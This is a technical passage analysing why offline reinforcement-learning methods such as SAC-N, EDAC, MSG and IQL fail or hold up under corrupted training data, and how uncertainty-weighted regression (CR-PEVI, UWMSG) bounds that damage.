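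$$V=r+\gamma\,(V-c\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{r}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma c\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For ten networks, $c$ is 1.54. With $\sigma=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total penalty is $0.99\times1.54/0.01$, or about 152. A policy that earns 1 at every step should have a value of 100, but its learned value is −52. The penalty is about 56 with two networks and 223 with fifty.

A large penalty isn't harmful in itself. If it is equal everywhere, it lowers the value of every action by the same amount and leaves their ranking intact. It also matters less when rewards are large. Suppose a policy earns 5 at every step and has a value of 500 without a penalty. With ten networks, a steady disagreement of 1.2 would lower that value by about 183, to 317, which is still well above zero.

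Negative values become harmful when an episode can end early. If Walker2d or Hopper falls over, the episode stops and the target for the last transition is just its reward, so the value of falling stays near zero. If corruption increases the ensemble's disagreement enough to push the value of walking down to −52, a policy that maximizes value will learn to fall.

An agent in HalfCheetah can't escape the penalty this way, because episodes always last 1,000 steps. This may be why SAC-N and EDAC survive random reward corruption only on HalfCheetah. No experiment has isolated this effect, and another possible explanation is that HalfCheetah's rewards are larger (SAC-N's return of 7,358 is about 7 per step), so the same noise matters less. Both methods also fail on HalfCheetah under dynamics corruption, which early endings can't explain.

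The direct evidence for falling values comes from IQL, which normally uses the smaller of two Q-values and so also subtracts a small penalty at every backup. Yang and colleagues compared it with a version using only one Q-network. Under dynamics corruption on Hopper, the normal version's average Q-value kept falling and became hugely negative, while the single-network version had higher returns.

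For most other kinds of corruption, taking the minimum helped rather than hurt, and IQL did notably worse with a single network. Yang and colleagues argue that the minimum helps there because the networks disagree more about corrupted transitions, which reduces the influence of those transitions on the policy. How reliably disagreement identifies corrupted data is a separate question.

The experiment didn't include SAC-N or EDAC, but two differences suggest that they are more vulnerable than IQL. For the same disagreement, the penalty with ten networks is 2.7 times as large as with two, so their values should fall faster than IQL's. They also evaluate the policy's own action at the next state, and the networks probably disagree more about that action than about recorded ones.

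This account does not directly explain MSG's failure, because MSG applies its penalty only in the policy update. However, the analysis by Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that the disagreement itself passes through the backups.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose each network makes an error with a standard deviation of 1 at every next state. If a network's errors are independent from one step to the next, they partly cancel, and the ensemble's standard deviation settles at

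$$\sqrt{\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\gamma^6+\dots}=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\approx 7.$$

If each network instead repeats the same error at every step, the standard deviation grows to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=99$. With $\kappa=4$, the penalty in the policy update is then 396, compared with 28 in the previous case. MSG can therefore become extremely pessimistic too, but the penalty doesn't feed back into the values.

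If the shared minimum makes SAC-N and EDAC more vulnerable to corruption, MSG should outperform them. This fits the results of Ye and colleagues, in which MSG had higher returns than both methods in all eight tests on Walker2d and Hopper. On Walker2d with random dynamics corruption, MSG's return was 2,123, while the other two were slightly below zero. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, MSG also beat EDAC on these two robots under random reward and dynamics corruption. But the advantage isn't consistent. Under adversarial reward corruption on Walker2d, EDAC scored 57.3 and MSG only 9.6.

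### A policy that follows the wrong gradient

SAC-N, EDAC and MSG update the policy along the gradient of the estimated value, so a false peak in that estimate can move the policy far from any recorded action, which weighted imitation prevents.

Yang and colleagues tested IQL's components by changing one at a time, using Hopper and Walker2d data with all four elements corrupted at a rate of 0.1. One variant replaced the expectile with a plain average ($\tau=0.5$). Another removed the separate value function $V$ and used the policy's own action in the targets. Both did worse than normal IQL. The last variant kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to maximize $Q(s,\pi(s))$ directly. Its return dropped to nearly zero, far below behavior cloning.

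Yang and colleagues concluded that imitation is the main reason for IQL's robustness. The result supports this, but less strongly than it seems to, because they reported no matching run on clean data. IQL's Q-function learns only from recorded actions, and nothing lowers its estimates for other actions, so a policy that follows its gradient without any penalty could fail on clean data too. Park and colleagues' gradient-following policies succeeded with an added term that kept them close to the data. This variant had neither that term nor the pessimism of SAC-N, EDAC and MSG, so the result doesn't show how much those methods' penalties would have helped.

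CQL, another method in the benchmark, also trains its policy by following the gradient of a Q-function, but under random reward corruption it averaged 57.6, close to IQL's 59.1 and far above EDAC's 15.2. Following the gradient is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. One difference is that CQL lowers the values of the policy's actions directly, whether or not the networks disagree about them. In an ensemble, a false reward enters the targets of all the networks, so they may agree on the wrong value and produce little penalty.

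Under dynamics corruption, imitation isn't enough to prevent a collapse either. IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper, where behavior cloning scored 19.5 from the same states and actions. The errors in IQL's values were enough to make it favour the wrong recorded actions. False targets and falling values therefore explain the failures under dynamics corruption better than following the gradient does, though following the gradient probably makes them worse. Yang and colleagues proved a bound on how much corruption can harm IQL's policy, but the proof assumes that IQL has already learned the correct value function, so it doesn't cover this failure.

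### Corrupted actions and corrupted observations

Corrupting an action or an observation leaves the reward and next state intact, so the target is still reasonable, but the networks learn it for the wrong action or state. The two kinds of corruption affect EDAC very differently. It averages 77.1 with randomly corrupted actions and 1.0 with randomly corrupted observations.

Random corruption of actions probably has a limited effect partly because the changes are mild and cancel out. Each coordinate is as likely to move up as down, so the average of many similar records is still about right. The behavior cloning results support this explanation. Behavior cloning copies the recorded actions directly, so it should be the first method to degrade, but random action corruption didn't lower its average score.

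EDAC's design may also help. Its policy does not copy the recorded actions, and its targets use actions drawn from the policy, so a false action affects only the state-action pair at which the networks fit the target. If the Q-function is fairly smooth, this blurs the values of nearby actions but does not move the highest-valued action very far. Medium-replay data also contains many different actions for similar states, which gives the networks more correct records to learn from. These explanations are conjectures, since no experiment has tested them separately.

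Stronger corruption removes much of this tolerance. When Yang and colleagues doubled the scale of the random changes to actions, EDAC's score fell from 100.8 to 31.9 on Hopper, but only from 83.2 to 77.5 on Walker2d. Adversarial changes at the normal scale lowered EDAC's average score across the three robots from 77.1 to 33.4. The adversary replaces a recorded action with a nearby one that has a low value but keeps the original reward and next state. The networks then learn that poor actions lead to good results, and these errors don't cancel because they are all biased in the same harmful direction.

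The damage from corrupted observations is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues attribute it to an additional shift in the distribution of states. A random change to the torques still gives an action the robot could take, but a random change to the joint angles and speeds may give a state it could never reach. EDAC trains both its Q-networks and its policy on these states. Behavior cloning trains only a policy on them and still averages 21.5, so the main damage probably comes through the Q-function.

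Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, propose a different explanation, that corruption leads training to *sharp minima*, weight settings where a small change raises the loss steeply, and that networks at such points generalize poorly. They trained IQL and RIQL with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that looks for flatter regions, and both methods improved under random and adversarial corruption. This makes the explanation plausible, but the optimizer could have improved generalization for other reasons. They didn't test it on SAC-N, EDAC or MSG.

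### When pessimism protects against wrong rewards

The collapse of the ensemble methods seems to conflict with an earlier finding that pessimism can make offline learning very tolerant of wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of its true value. On many datasets the learned policies still did well, and some outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

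The study tested five algorithms and trained about 16,000 agents. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. The others were IQL, CQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a sequence of past states and a desired return. The study did not test SAC-N, EDAC or MSG.

Li and colleagues explain the result by combining a property of the algorithms with a property of the data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm avoids actions that could lead it away from the recorded states and actions, now or later. They proved that it approximately solves

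$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\text{ staying within the data},$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the value of the policy $\pi$ under the wrong reward $\tilde r$. They call this tendency the *survival instinct*. It leads to a good policy if the data has a *positive bias*, meaning that every policy able to stay within the data for a long time also does well under the true reward.

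A small grid with a key and some lava illustrates this. Recordings that touch the lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm gives low values to anything that leads beyond the recorded data, so it treats the short recordings as bad. The only way to remain within the data is to go to the key, and the algorithm learned to do so with all three kinds of wrong reward. Behavior cloning failed because it also copied the bad recordings.

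Several Hopper and Walker2d datasets have a similar bias because an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to be better. In the Hopper "medium" dataset, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. ATAC and PSPI generally learned good policies from wrong rewards on such data. CQL almost completely failed on all the Walker2d datasets, so not every form of pessimism protects against wrong rewards.

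The medium-replay datasets, which the corruption benchmark mainly uses, offer less protection. They contain the behavior of many policies, so a robot can stay within the data in several ways, some of them poor. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than true rewards on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, all episodes have the same length, and the algorithms usually did no better than behavior cloning.

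The rewards in the two sets of experiments also differ in size. Li and colleagues changed every reward, but their random rewards lay between 0 and 1, and their theory limits rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues changed only 30 percent of the rewards but drew the replacements from −30 to 30, so the standard deviation of their random rewards was 60 times as large. A penalty that outweighs a false reward of 1 may be far too small to outweigh one of 30.

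Li and colleagues also removed the terminal transitions from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they trained on wrong rewards. Otherwise, an agent trained on reversed rewards could have avoided further negative rewards by falling over. Their results therefore don't show that pessimism protects a robot when falling avoids negative values, and the repeated penalties of SAC-N and EDAC may create that situation.

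Li and colleagues altered only the rewards. Their argument relies on correct states, actions and next states, because these determine what counts as staying within the data. Corrupted observations and dynamics make the limits of the data unreliable. A pessimistic method may then stay close to states that the robot can't reach, or avoid a good action because its recorded next state is wrong.

Pessimism is most likely to help when only the rewards are wrong, the errors are small compared with the penalty, and almost any behaviour that stays within the data is good. Random reward corruption on medium-replay data violates the last two conditions. A false reward of 30 can make a poor recorded action look excellent, and pessimism does little to discourage that action because it is in the dataset.

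## Why weighting samples by uncertainty limits the effect of corruption

Pessimism lowers the values of uncertain actions, but the networks still learn from the false targets. Ye and colleagues use uncertainty earlier, in the regression that fits the Q-function. Their method gives a transition less weight when the rest of the dataset contains little information about that state and action. They proved that this limits the damage from false rewards and next states for an idealized algorithm that solves each regression exactly. Their neural-network method, UWMSG, approximates this algorithm by using ensemble disagreement as the uncertainty.

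### Cumulative corruption

The theory assumes $n$ episodes of $H$ steps each, without discounting, and scales the rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. During data collection, an adversary sees each state and action and can then change the reward and the next state. The collector continues from the false next state, so a single change can alter the rest of the episode. Ye and colleagues therefore count only how far each change shifts a Bellman target, instead of comparing the records one by one with a clean version.

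Let $\mathcal{T}^h g(s,a)$ be the expected value of $r+g(s')$ at step $h$ in the true environment, where $g$ is a value function for the next step. Let $\mathcal{T}^h_i g(s,a)$ be the same quantity under the corruption in episode $i$. The *cumulative corruption* is then

$$\zeta=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert\zeta_i^h\rvert,\qquad \zeta_i^h=(\mathcal{T}^h g-\mathcal{T}^h_i g)(s_i^h,a_i^h).$$

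Lowering a reward by 0.2 adds 0.2 to $\zeta$. Replacing a next state worth 0.7 with one worth 0.4 adds 0.3. Only the total matters, so shifting 1,000 targets by 1 gives the same $\zeta=1000$ as shifting 10,000 targets by 0.1.

### What corruption does to ordinary least squares

With a single step ($H=1$), learning the Q-function is plain regression. Write $z_i$ for a recorded state-action pair and $y_i$ for its target, so that

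$$y_i=\bar f(z_i)+\zeta_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\bar f$ is the true function and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with mean zero. Least squares picks the function $\hat f$ with the smallest squared error from a class $\mathcal{F}$ that also contains $\bar f$. Its distance from the truth, summed over the data, splits into three parts:

$$\sum_i(\hat f-\bar f)^2=\underbrace{\sum_i\left[(\hat f-y_i)^2-(\bar f-y_i)^2\right]}_{\text{fit}}+\underbrace{2\sum_i(\hat f-\bar f)\,\varepsilon_i}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{2\sum_i(\hat f-\bar f)\,\zeta_i}_{\text{corruption}},$$

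with $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ evaluated at $z_i$.

The fit term is never positive, because $\hat f$ fits the recorded targets at least as well as $\bar f$ does. The noise term contributes about $\ln N$. In this section $N$ is the *covering number* of $\mathcal{F}$, the smallest number of functions that approximate every function in $\mathcal{F}$ to a given accuracy, and not the number of networks. Random errors mostly cancel, and only a flexible class, with a large $N$, can fit much of what remains.

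Corruption need not cancel, because an adversary can push every target in the same direction. All predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the corruption term can be as large as $2\zeta$. Leaving out constants, the square root of the total error is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\zeta+\ln N}.$$

This is the *confidence radius*, the distance from $\hat f$ within which the true function should lie. A pessimistic algorithm multiplies its uncertainty about an action by this radius to get the penalty, so a larger radius makes the algorithm more pessimistic everywhere. With $\ln N=10$, the radius is about 3 on clean data and $\sqrt{1010}\approx32$ when $\zeta=1000$.

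### How the weights work

The bound of $2\zeta$ allows for a fitted function that follows every false target, which can happen only where few other records constrain the function. In linear regression with feature vectors $x_i$, an error of $c_i$ in one target shifts the estimated coefficients by $\Lambda^{-1}x_ic_i$, where $\Lambda=\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$. The shift is large if the other records provide little information about the direction of $x_i$.

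*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used this fact to weight the records. In each round of a contextual bandit, the learner takes a single action and sees only that action's reward. Each record gets the weight $\min\{1,\alpha/\lVert x_i\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}\}$, where $\lVert x\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}$ and $\Lambda$ now includes the weights of earlier records. Corruption could make earlier efficient algorithms that made no special assumptions lose reward proportional to $C\sqrt K$, where $C$ is the total corruption and $K$ is the number of rounds. Weighting reduces this possible loss to one proportional to $C$. For $K=10{,}000$ and $C=100$, ignoring the dimension, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 100. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual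 Bandits* (2022) extended the weights to general function classes, still for online learning.

Ye and colleagues adapted them to a fixed dataset. They divide the squared error of each record by

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\lvert f(z_i)-f'(z_i)\rvert}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j (f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The fraction compares two functions from the class. The numerator is how much they differ at $z_i$, and the denominator is how much they differ over the whole dataset. If two functions can nearly agree on the dataset and still differ widely at $z_i$, the other records leave the value at $z_i$ open, and the ratio is high. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the level of uncertainty above which a record starts to lose weight.

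For linear functions, the ratio is at most $\sqrt{x_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}x_i}$, with $\Lambda=\sum_jx_jx_j^\top/\sigma_j^2$. Without the weights, the square of this bound is the record's statistical leverage. The reciprocal of the square is the effective number of records in the direction of $x_i$.

Suppose the true function is $0.5x$. The dataset has 100 correct records at $x=0.1$ and one false record at $x=1$, with a target of 1 instead of 0.5. Ordinary least squares through the origin gives a slope of 0.75, so the false record has moved the slope halfway from the true value of 0.5 to 1. The false record's uncertainty ratio is 0.71, ten times that of the others. With $\alpha=0.1$, its error ends up divided by about 9.5 while the other records keep full weight, and the slope falls to 0.55.

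The weights depend only on the states and actions, though, not on the targets. If the record at $x=1$ were correct and the other 100 targets were all too high by 0.05, the slope would be 0.75 without weights and 0.95 with them. Weighting would then make the result worse, because it limits the influence of any single record, whether or not that record is correct.

Weighting also does not change the fit if the Q-function is a lookup table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, because all records of a pair have the same weight and their average stays the same. Weighting helps only if the Q-function generalizes across pairs, so that a false target at a rare pair would otherwise distort the values of other pairs.

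### From weights to a smaller radius

Let $L$ be the weighted error, $\sum_i(\hat f(z_i)-\bar f(z_i))^2/\sigma_i^2$. Both $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ belong to $\mathcal{F}$, so their difference at $z_i$ can't exceed the uncertainty ratio times $\sqrt{\lambda+L}$. The ratio in turn is at most $2\alpha\sigma_i^2$, where the 2 allows for weights that are only approximately right. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ cancels the uncertainty, which leaves

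$$\sum_i\frac{\lvert\hat f(z_i)-\bar f(z_i)\rvert\,\lvert\zeta_i\rvert}{\sigma_i^2}\le 2\alpha\zeta\sqrt{\lambda+L}.$$

The noise still contributes about $\ln N$. Without constants, $L$ is therefore at most $\ln N+\alpha\zeta\sqrt L$, and solving for $\sqrt L$ gives a radius of

$$\alpha\zeta+\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

In the earlier example, with $\ln N=10$ and $\zeta=1000$, Ye and colleagues' choice of $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{10}/1000\approx0.003$. Both terms then equal 3.2, and the radius is about 6 instead of 32.

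### Computing the weights and the policy

Each weight depends on all the others. In online learning, the algorithm can set the weight of each new record from the earlier ones. A fixed dataset has no such order, so Ye and colleagues compute the weights by iteration. They start with every $\sigma_i^2$ equal to 1, compute all the uncertainty ratios, update all the weights, and repeat. Lowering the weight of some records leaves less information in the dataset, so the ratios can only rise and $\sigma_i^2$ never decreases. Each $\sigma_i^2$ also has an upper limit, so the process converges. The algorithm stops once no $\sigma_i^2$ has more than doubled in a round, and the resulting weights are accurate to within a factor of 2. For the false record in the regression example, $\sigma_i^2$ goes from 1 to 7.1 and then to 9.4, where the algorithm stops.

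The full algorithm, corruption-robust pessimistic value iteration (CR-PEVI), works backwards from the last step of the episode, starting with a value of zero after step $H$. At each step $h$, it does the following:

1. Compute the weights from the states and actions recorded at step $h$.
2. Fit $\hat f^h$ by weighted least squares to the targets $r+\max_{a'}f^{h+1}(s',a')$, where $f^{h+1}$ is the pessimistic Q-function from the step after.
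3. Compute a *bonus* $b^h(s,a)$ for every state and action, which is the uncertainty ratio again, now for pairs that need not be in the dataset. (The name comes from online learning, where algorithms add this quantity to encourage exploration.)
4. Subtract the bonus times the confidence radius $\beta^h$, and replace negative results with zero:

$$f^h(s,a)=\max\left(0,\ \hat f^h(s,a)-\beta^h b^h(s,a)\right).$$

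5. Let the policy at step $h$ choose the action with the highest $f^h$.

CR-PEVI is therefore pessimistic in much the same way as a method that uses an LCB. Like SAC-N and EDAC, it subtracts a penalty at every backup, but its values can't fall below zero. Zero is always a safe lower bound because rewards in this theory are never negative.

### How much reward the policy can lose

Ye and colleagues bound the *suboptimality*, the expected reward that the learned policy loses relative to the best policy in the clean environment. Any such bound requires an assumption about coverage, since no algorithm can learn about parts of the environment that are missing from the data. Their main assumption is that, for some constant $c>0$ and any two functions in the class,

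$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(z_i)-f'(z_i)\right)^2\ \ge\ c\,\max_z\left(f(z)-f'(z)\right)^2.$$

If two functions differ anywhere, they must also differ noticeably on the dataset. This is *uniform coverage*, and it is a strong requirement. For linear functions of $d$ features, it means that the data vary in every direction, and $c$ can't exceed $1/d$. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the suboptimality is then at most

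$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{c\,n}}+\frac{\zeta}{c\,n}.$$

The first term is what an algorithm would lose on clean data. In a linear problem with the best possible coverage, the second term is $d\zeta/n$, so the corruption does not increase the order of the loss as long as $\zeta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt n$.

If $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $n$, more data doesn't reduce the second term. This happens in the corruption benchmark, where a fixed share of the transitions is false. Suppose 30 percent of the targets at one step are wrong by 0.1 on average, so $\zeta/n$ is 0.03. With 50 features, the theorem then bounds the loss by 1.5, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 1.

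False records keep too much weight if $\alpha$ is too large, but if it is too small, the method discards so much information that the penalties grow. In the example with $\ln N=10$ and $\zeta=1000$, if $H=1$ and $cn=10{,}000$, the bound from the proof is 0.26 for the recommended $\alpha$, 1.1 for a value ten times smaller and 0.46 for a value ten times larger, again without constants.

Under uniform coverage, however, ordinary regression is also fairly robust. The assumption implies that $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ differ by at most $\sqrt{L/(cn)}$ at every point, where $L$ is now the unweighted error. The corruption term is then at most $2\zeta\sqrt{L/(cn)}$, and the radius is about $\zeta/\sqrt{cn}+\sqrt{\ln N}$. The bonus is at most $1/\sqrt{cn}$. Multiplying the radius by the bonus and summing over the steps gives the same bound as for weighted regression. Ye and colleagues' proof shows that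 all the weights equal 1 when coverage is uniform and $\zeta$ is below $H\sqrt{cn\ln N}$. The theorem therefore shows that weighting is safe under uniform coverage, but not that it is necessary.

Weights should matter more when coverage is uneven. For that case, Ye and colleagues give another bound that replaces $1/c$ with a coefficient measuring how much uncertainty the dataset leaves about the best policy's states and actions. But the coefficient includes the weights, which depend on $\zeta$ through $\alpha$, so the bound doesn't directly show how the loss grows with corruption.

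### Why no algorithm can do much better

Ye and colleagues also proved that, for linear problems, even an algorithm that knows $\zeta$ must lose an amount of order $d\zeta/n$ in some environment. They adapted the argument for this lower bound from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

In a lookup table with 100 state-action pairs and 100 records of each, an adversary who can change 50 rewards by 1 controls only 0.5 percent of the data. But if all 50 changes affect the same pair, they shift its average reward by 0.5. If the data show an average of 0.75 for this pair and 0.5 for another, the data could be clean, or the first pair's true average could be 0.25. The learner can't tell which, and choosing the wrong pair loses 0.25 in either case. Here $d=100$, $\zeta=50$ and $n=10{,}000$, so $d\zeta/n$ is 0.5 and the unavoidable loss is half of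 that.

The factor $d$ arises because the adversary can concentrate on the pair with the fewest records. It doesn't arise in estimating a single mean from partly false data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once $d$ reaches about $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of false records.

### The comparison with a square-root bound

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also works backwards through the episode, but it uses a regression method that tolerates outliers instead of weights. Without uniform coverage, its loss due to corruption is of order $\sqrt{d\kappa\epsilon}$, ignoring $H$ and a further factor of up to $\sqrt d$. Here $\kappa$ measures how poorly the data cover the situations that a good policy meets. In a lookup table, it is the largest ratio of how often that policy visits a state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the data.

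Ye and colleagues present their bound as an improvement because it grows with $\zeta/n$ rather than its square root, but they assume uniform coverage and the result they compare it with does not. At a corruption rate of 1 percent, the square root is 0.1, ten times the rate. Under uniform coverage, the loss of Zhang and colleagues' method also grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, without any pessimism. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) lists both methods with the same bound in that case. This dependence on coverage seems to hold more widely. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work achieved the proportional rate only with uniform coverage, and $\sqrt\epsilon$ with weaker coverage. The paper's own algorithms for several interacting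 agents follow the same pattern.

The two theories also measure corruption differently. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the adversary inspects the finished dataset and can replace up to a share $\epsilon$ of the transitions with anything, including false states and actions. Each altered transition counts equally, however small the change. In Ye and colleagues' model, the adversary may alter every transition as long as the total shift in the targets stays below $\zeta$. A small error in every reward would make $\epsilon$ equal to 1 but might leave $\zeta$ small. Neither model is more general than the other. The corruption benchmark is closer to Zhang and colleagues' model in that it alters the data after collection.

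### What the theorem needs and practice lacks

CR-PEVI requires $\zeta$ to set both $\alpha$ and the confidence radius, but someone with a faulty log rarely knows how faulty it is. Zhang and colleagues proved that this problem has no general solution without full coverage. In their example, there are two actions. Suppose 5 percent of the records concern the first action and all of those show a reward of 1, while the second action averages 0.5. If the data are clean, the first action is better. But an adversary who controls 5 percent of the records could have produced the same data when the first action's reward is always 0. An algorithm that does well on clean data has to choose the first action, so in the corrupted case it receives 0.5 less than it would from the second. An online learner could try the first action a few more times to distinguish the two cases.

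Ye and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ when $\zeta$ is unknown. This should preserve the clean-data rate if $\zeta$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$. For a million episodes, that allows a total corruption of about 1,000, equivalent to shifting a single target by the maximum amount in one of every thousand episodes. In their experiments, they tuned $\alpha$ instead, which usually requires access to the environment.

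The theory assumes uniform coverage, which is unlikely in robot data. Even in the medium-replay datasets, most combinations of joint positions and torques never occur. The theory also assumes that the function class contains the exact result of every backup, which nobody can check for a neural network.

The theorem covers false rewards and next states, but not false states and actions. Even if one treats a record with a false state as a false target for the state it shows, and counts the difference in $\zeta$, the proof doesn't address how false states affect the weights and the coverage assumption. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to observation corruption, under which EDAC and MSG almost completely fail.

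### Learned models and sparse features

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the weights to methods that learn a model of the environment and plan with it. These methods estimate next-state probabilities by maximum likelihood instead of least squares, so the uncertainty ratio compares two candidate models by how much their predicted probabilities differ. The offline algorithm, CR-PMLE, computes its weights with the same kind of iteration and chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible model. Under uniform coverage, its loss from corruption is again proportional to the total corruption divided by the dataset size, which matches a lower bound up to a factor of $H$.

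This theory assumes that the rewards are known and that the adversary never produces a next state impossible in the true environment. The benchmark's random changes to joint angles and speeds would often break the second assumption. The paper leaves a practical algorithm to future work.

Tran and colleagues found a weakness in how algorithms such as CR-PEVI apply pessimism. They studied *sparse* problems, in which there are more features than records but only a few unknown features, $s$ out of $d$, affect the rewards and transitions. To be safe at every state and action, these algorithms have to calculate the bonus for each state-action pair using the worst set of $2s$ features for that pair, which makes the bonus too large.

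One example uses features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For any fixed set of $2s$ features, about half are 1 in a typical record, and the squared uncertainty averages $s/\lambda$. If the learner can pick a new set for each record, it can nearly always find $2s$ features that are all 1, and the average becomes $2s/\lambda$. The difference, $s/\lambda$, is large because $\lambda$ is usually of order $1/\sqrt{\text{number of records}}$, but the squared uncertainty only doubles. The example shows that the usual guarantee fails, but not that the algorithm performs badly.

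The problem arises even without corruption. Value iteration needs a penalty at every point because it chooses its policy after estimating the values, and that policy will favor any action whose penalty is too small. Tran and colleagues avoid this with an actor-critic method, which fixes a policy first and then estimates its value pessimistically. Only the total value from the starting state has to be a lower bound, so the estimates for individual actions can be less pessimistic. The loss from corruption is then of order $\sqrt{\kappa s\epsilon}$, with $s$ in place of $d$, although no known algorithm computes this solution efficiently. Tran and colleagues note that the extra pessimism causes no difficulty in problems with few features.

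## How UWMSG weights transitions by ensemble disagreement

UWMSG (Uncertainty-Weighted MSG), the practical method of Ye and colleagues, is MSG with a weight on each transition's training loss. It replaces CR-PEVI's uncertainty ratio with the disagreement of a Q-ensemble. CR-PEVI can't run on neural networks as it stands, because computing the ratio requires a search over all pairs of functions in the class for every transition.

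### The training step

UWMSG trains ten Q-networks, and each has its own target network. One step runs as follows.

1. Draw 256 transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the dataset.
2. For each next state, draw an action $a'$ from the current policy and form a separate target for each network, $y_i=r+\gamma Q'_i(s',a')$.
3. Compute the ensemble disagreement at the recorded state and action, and convert it into a number $\sigma(s,a)\ge 1$.
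4. Move each network by a gradient step on the weighted error

$$\frac{\left(Q_i(s,a)-y_i\right)^2}{\sigma(s,a)^2}.$$

5. Draw new actions from the policy and adjust it to increase MSG's LCB, $\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i-\kappa\operatorname{std}_i Q_i$, with $\kappa$ equal to 4 or 6.
6. Move each target network slightly towards its Q-network.

The code builds on SAC-N, so the targets and the policy objective also contain SAC's entropy bonus. Step 4 treats $\sigma$ as a constant. If gradients flowed through it, training could lower the loss by increasing the ensemble's disagreement instead of fitting the targets better.

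UWMSG is identical to MSG when $\sigma=1$ everywhere. The official code, *Uncertainty Weighted MSG for Offline RL with Data Corruption* by YangRui2015, runs both methods from the same script, and removing one option switches the weights off. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of the weights well.

UWMSG uses uncertainty twice, on the data in step 4 and on the policy in step 5. According to Ye and colleagues, the weight measures the variance of the corrupted data, while the LCB penalizes out-of-distribution actions. But both use the same standard deviation, computed at the recorded action for the weight and at the policy's action for the LCB. When the two actions are close, high disagreement weakens the training signal and lowers the action's estimated value. These effects may reinforce each other, since a transition with little weight does little to reduce the networks' disagreement.

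The weights matter mostly relative to one another. If the disagreement is 4 at every transition, all the losses shrink by the same factor and the best fit stays the same. The optimizer, Adam, also rescales its gradients, which largely cancels any common factor.

### Two formulas for the weight

In their main text, Ye and colleagues define

$$\sigma(s,a)=\max\left(\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a),\,1\right).$$

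A disagreement of 4 makes $\sigma^2$ equal to 16, so the transition gets a weight of 1/16. Their appendix gives a formula with two more parameters:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\operatorname{clip}\left(\mu\,\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a),\,1,\,M\right).$$

The clip keeps $\sigma$ between 1 and $M$, with $M=10$ in all the experiments. Transitions with little disagreement therefore keep their full weight, and no weight falls below 1/100. The uncertainty ratio $\mu$ sets where the weights begin to fall. With $\mu=0.5$, a disagreement of 4 gives $\sigma=2$ and a weight of 1/4.

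| $\mu$ | Weight starts to fall at a disagreement of | Weight at a disagreement of 4 | Weight reaches 1/100 at a disagreement of | Experimental settings (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.69 | 33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 14 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 10 | 1 |

The two formulas agree when $\mu=1$ and the disagreement is at most 10. Both differ from the theory for CR-PEVI, which sets $\sigma^2$, not $\sigma$, to the larger of 1 and the scaled uncertainty. The weight is therefore inversely proportional to the uncertainty in CR-PEVI but to its square in UWMSG. With a scale of 1, a disagreement of 4 would give a weight of 1/4 under the CR-PEVI rule instead of 1/16. The proof for CR-PEVI requires $\sigma^2$ to lie between half its ideal value and that value. Squaring the uncertainty keeps $\sigma^2$ above the lower limit, which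 limits the effect of corruption, but pushes it above the upper limit, which stops the method from discarding too much information.

### Tuning the uncertainty ratio

Disagreement is measured in units of value, so its size depends on the size of a task's rewards. If rewards and values were ten times larger, the same $\mu$ would reduce the weight of many more transitions. Ye and colleagues therefore chose $\mu$ separately for each robot and type of corruption, from the five values in the table. They chose either 4 or 6 for $\kappa$ and used the same value for MSG.

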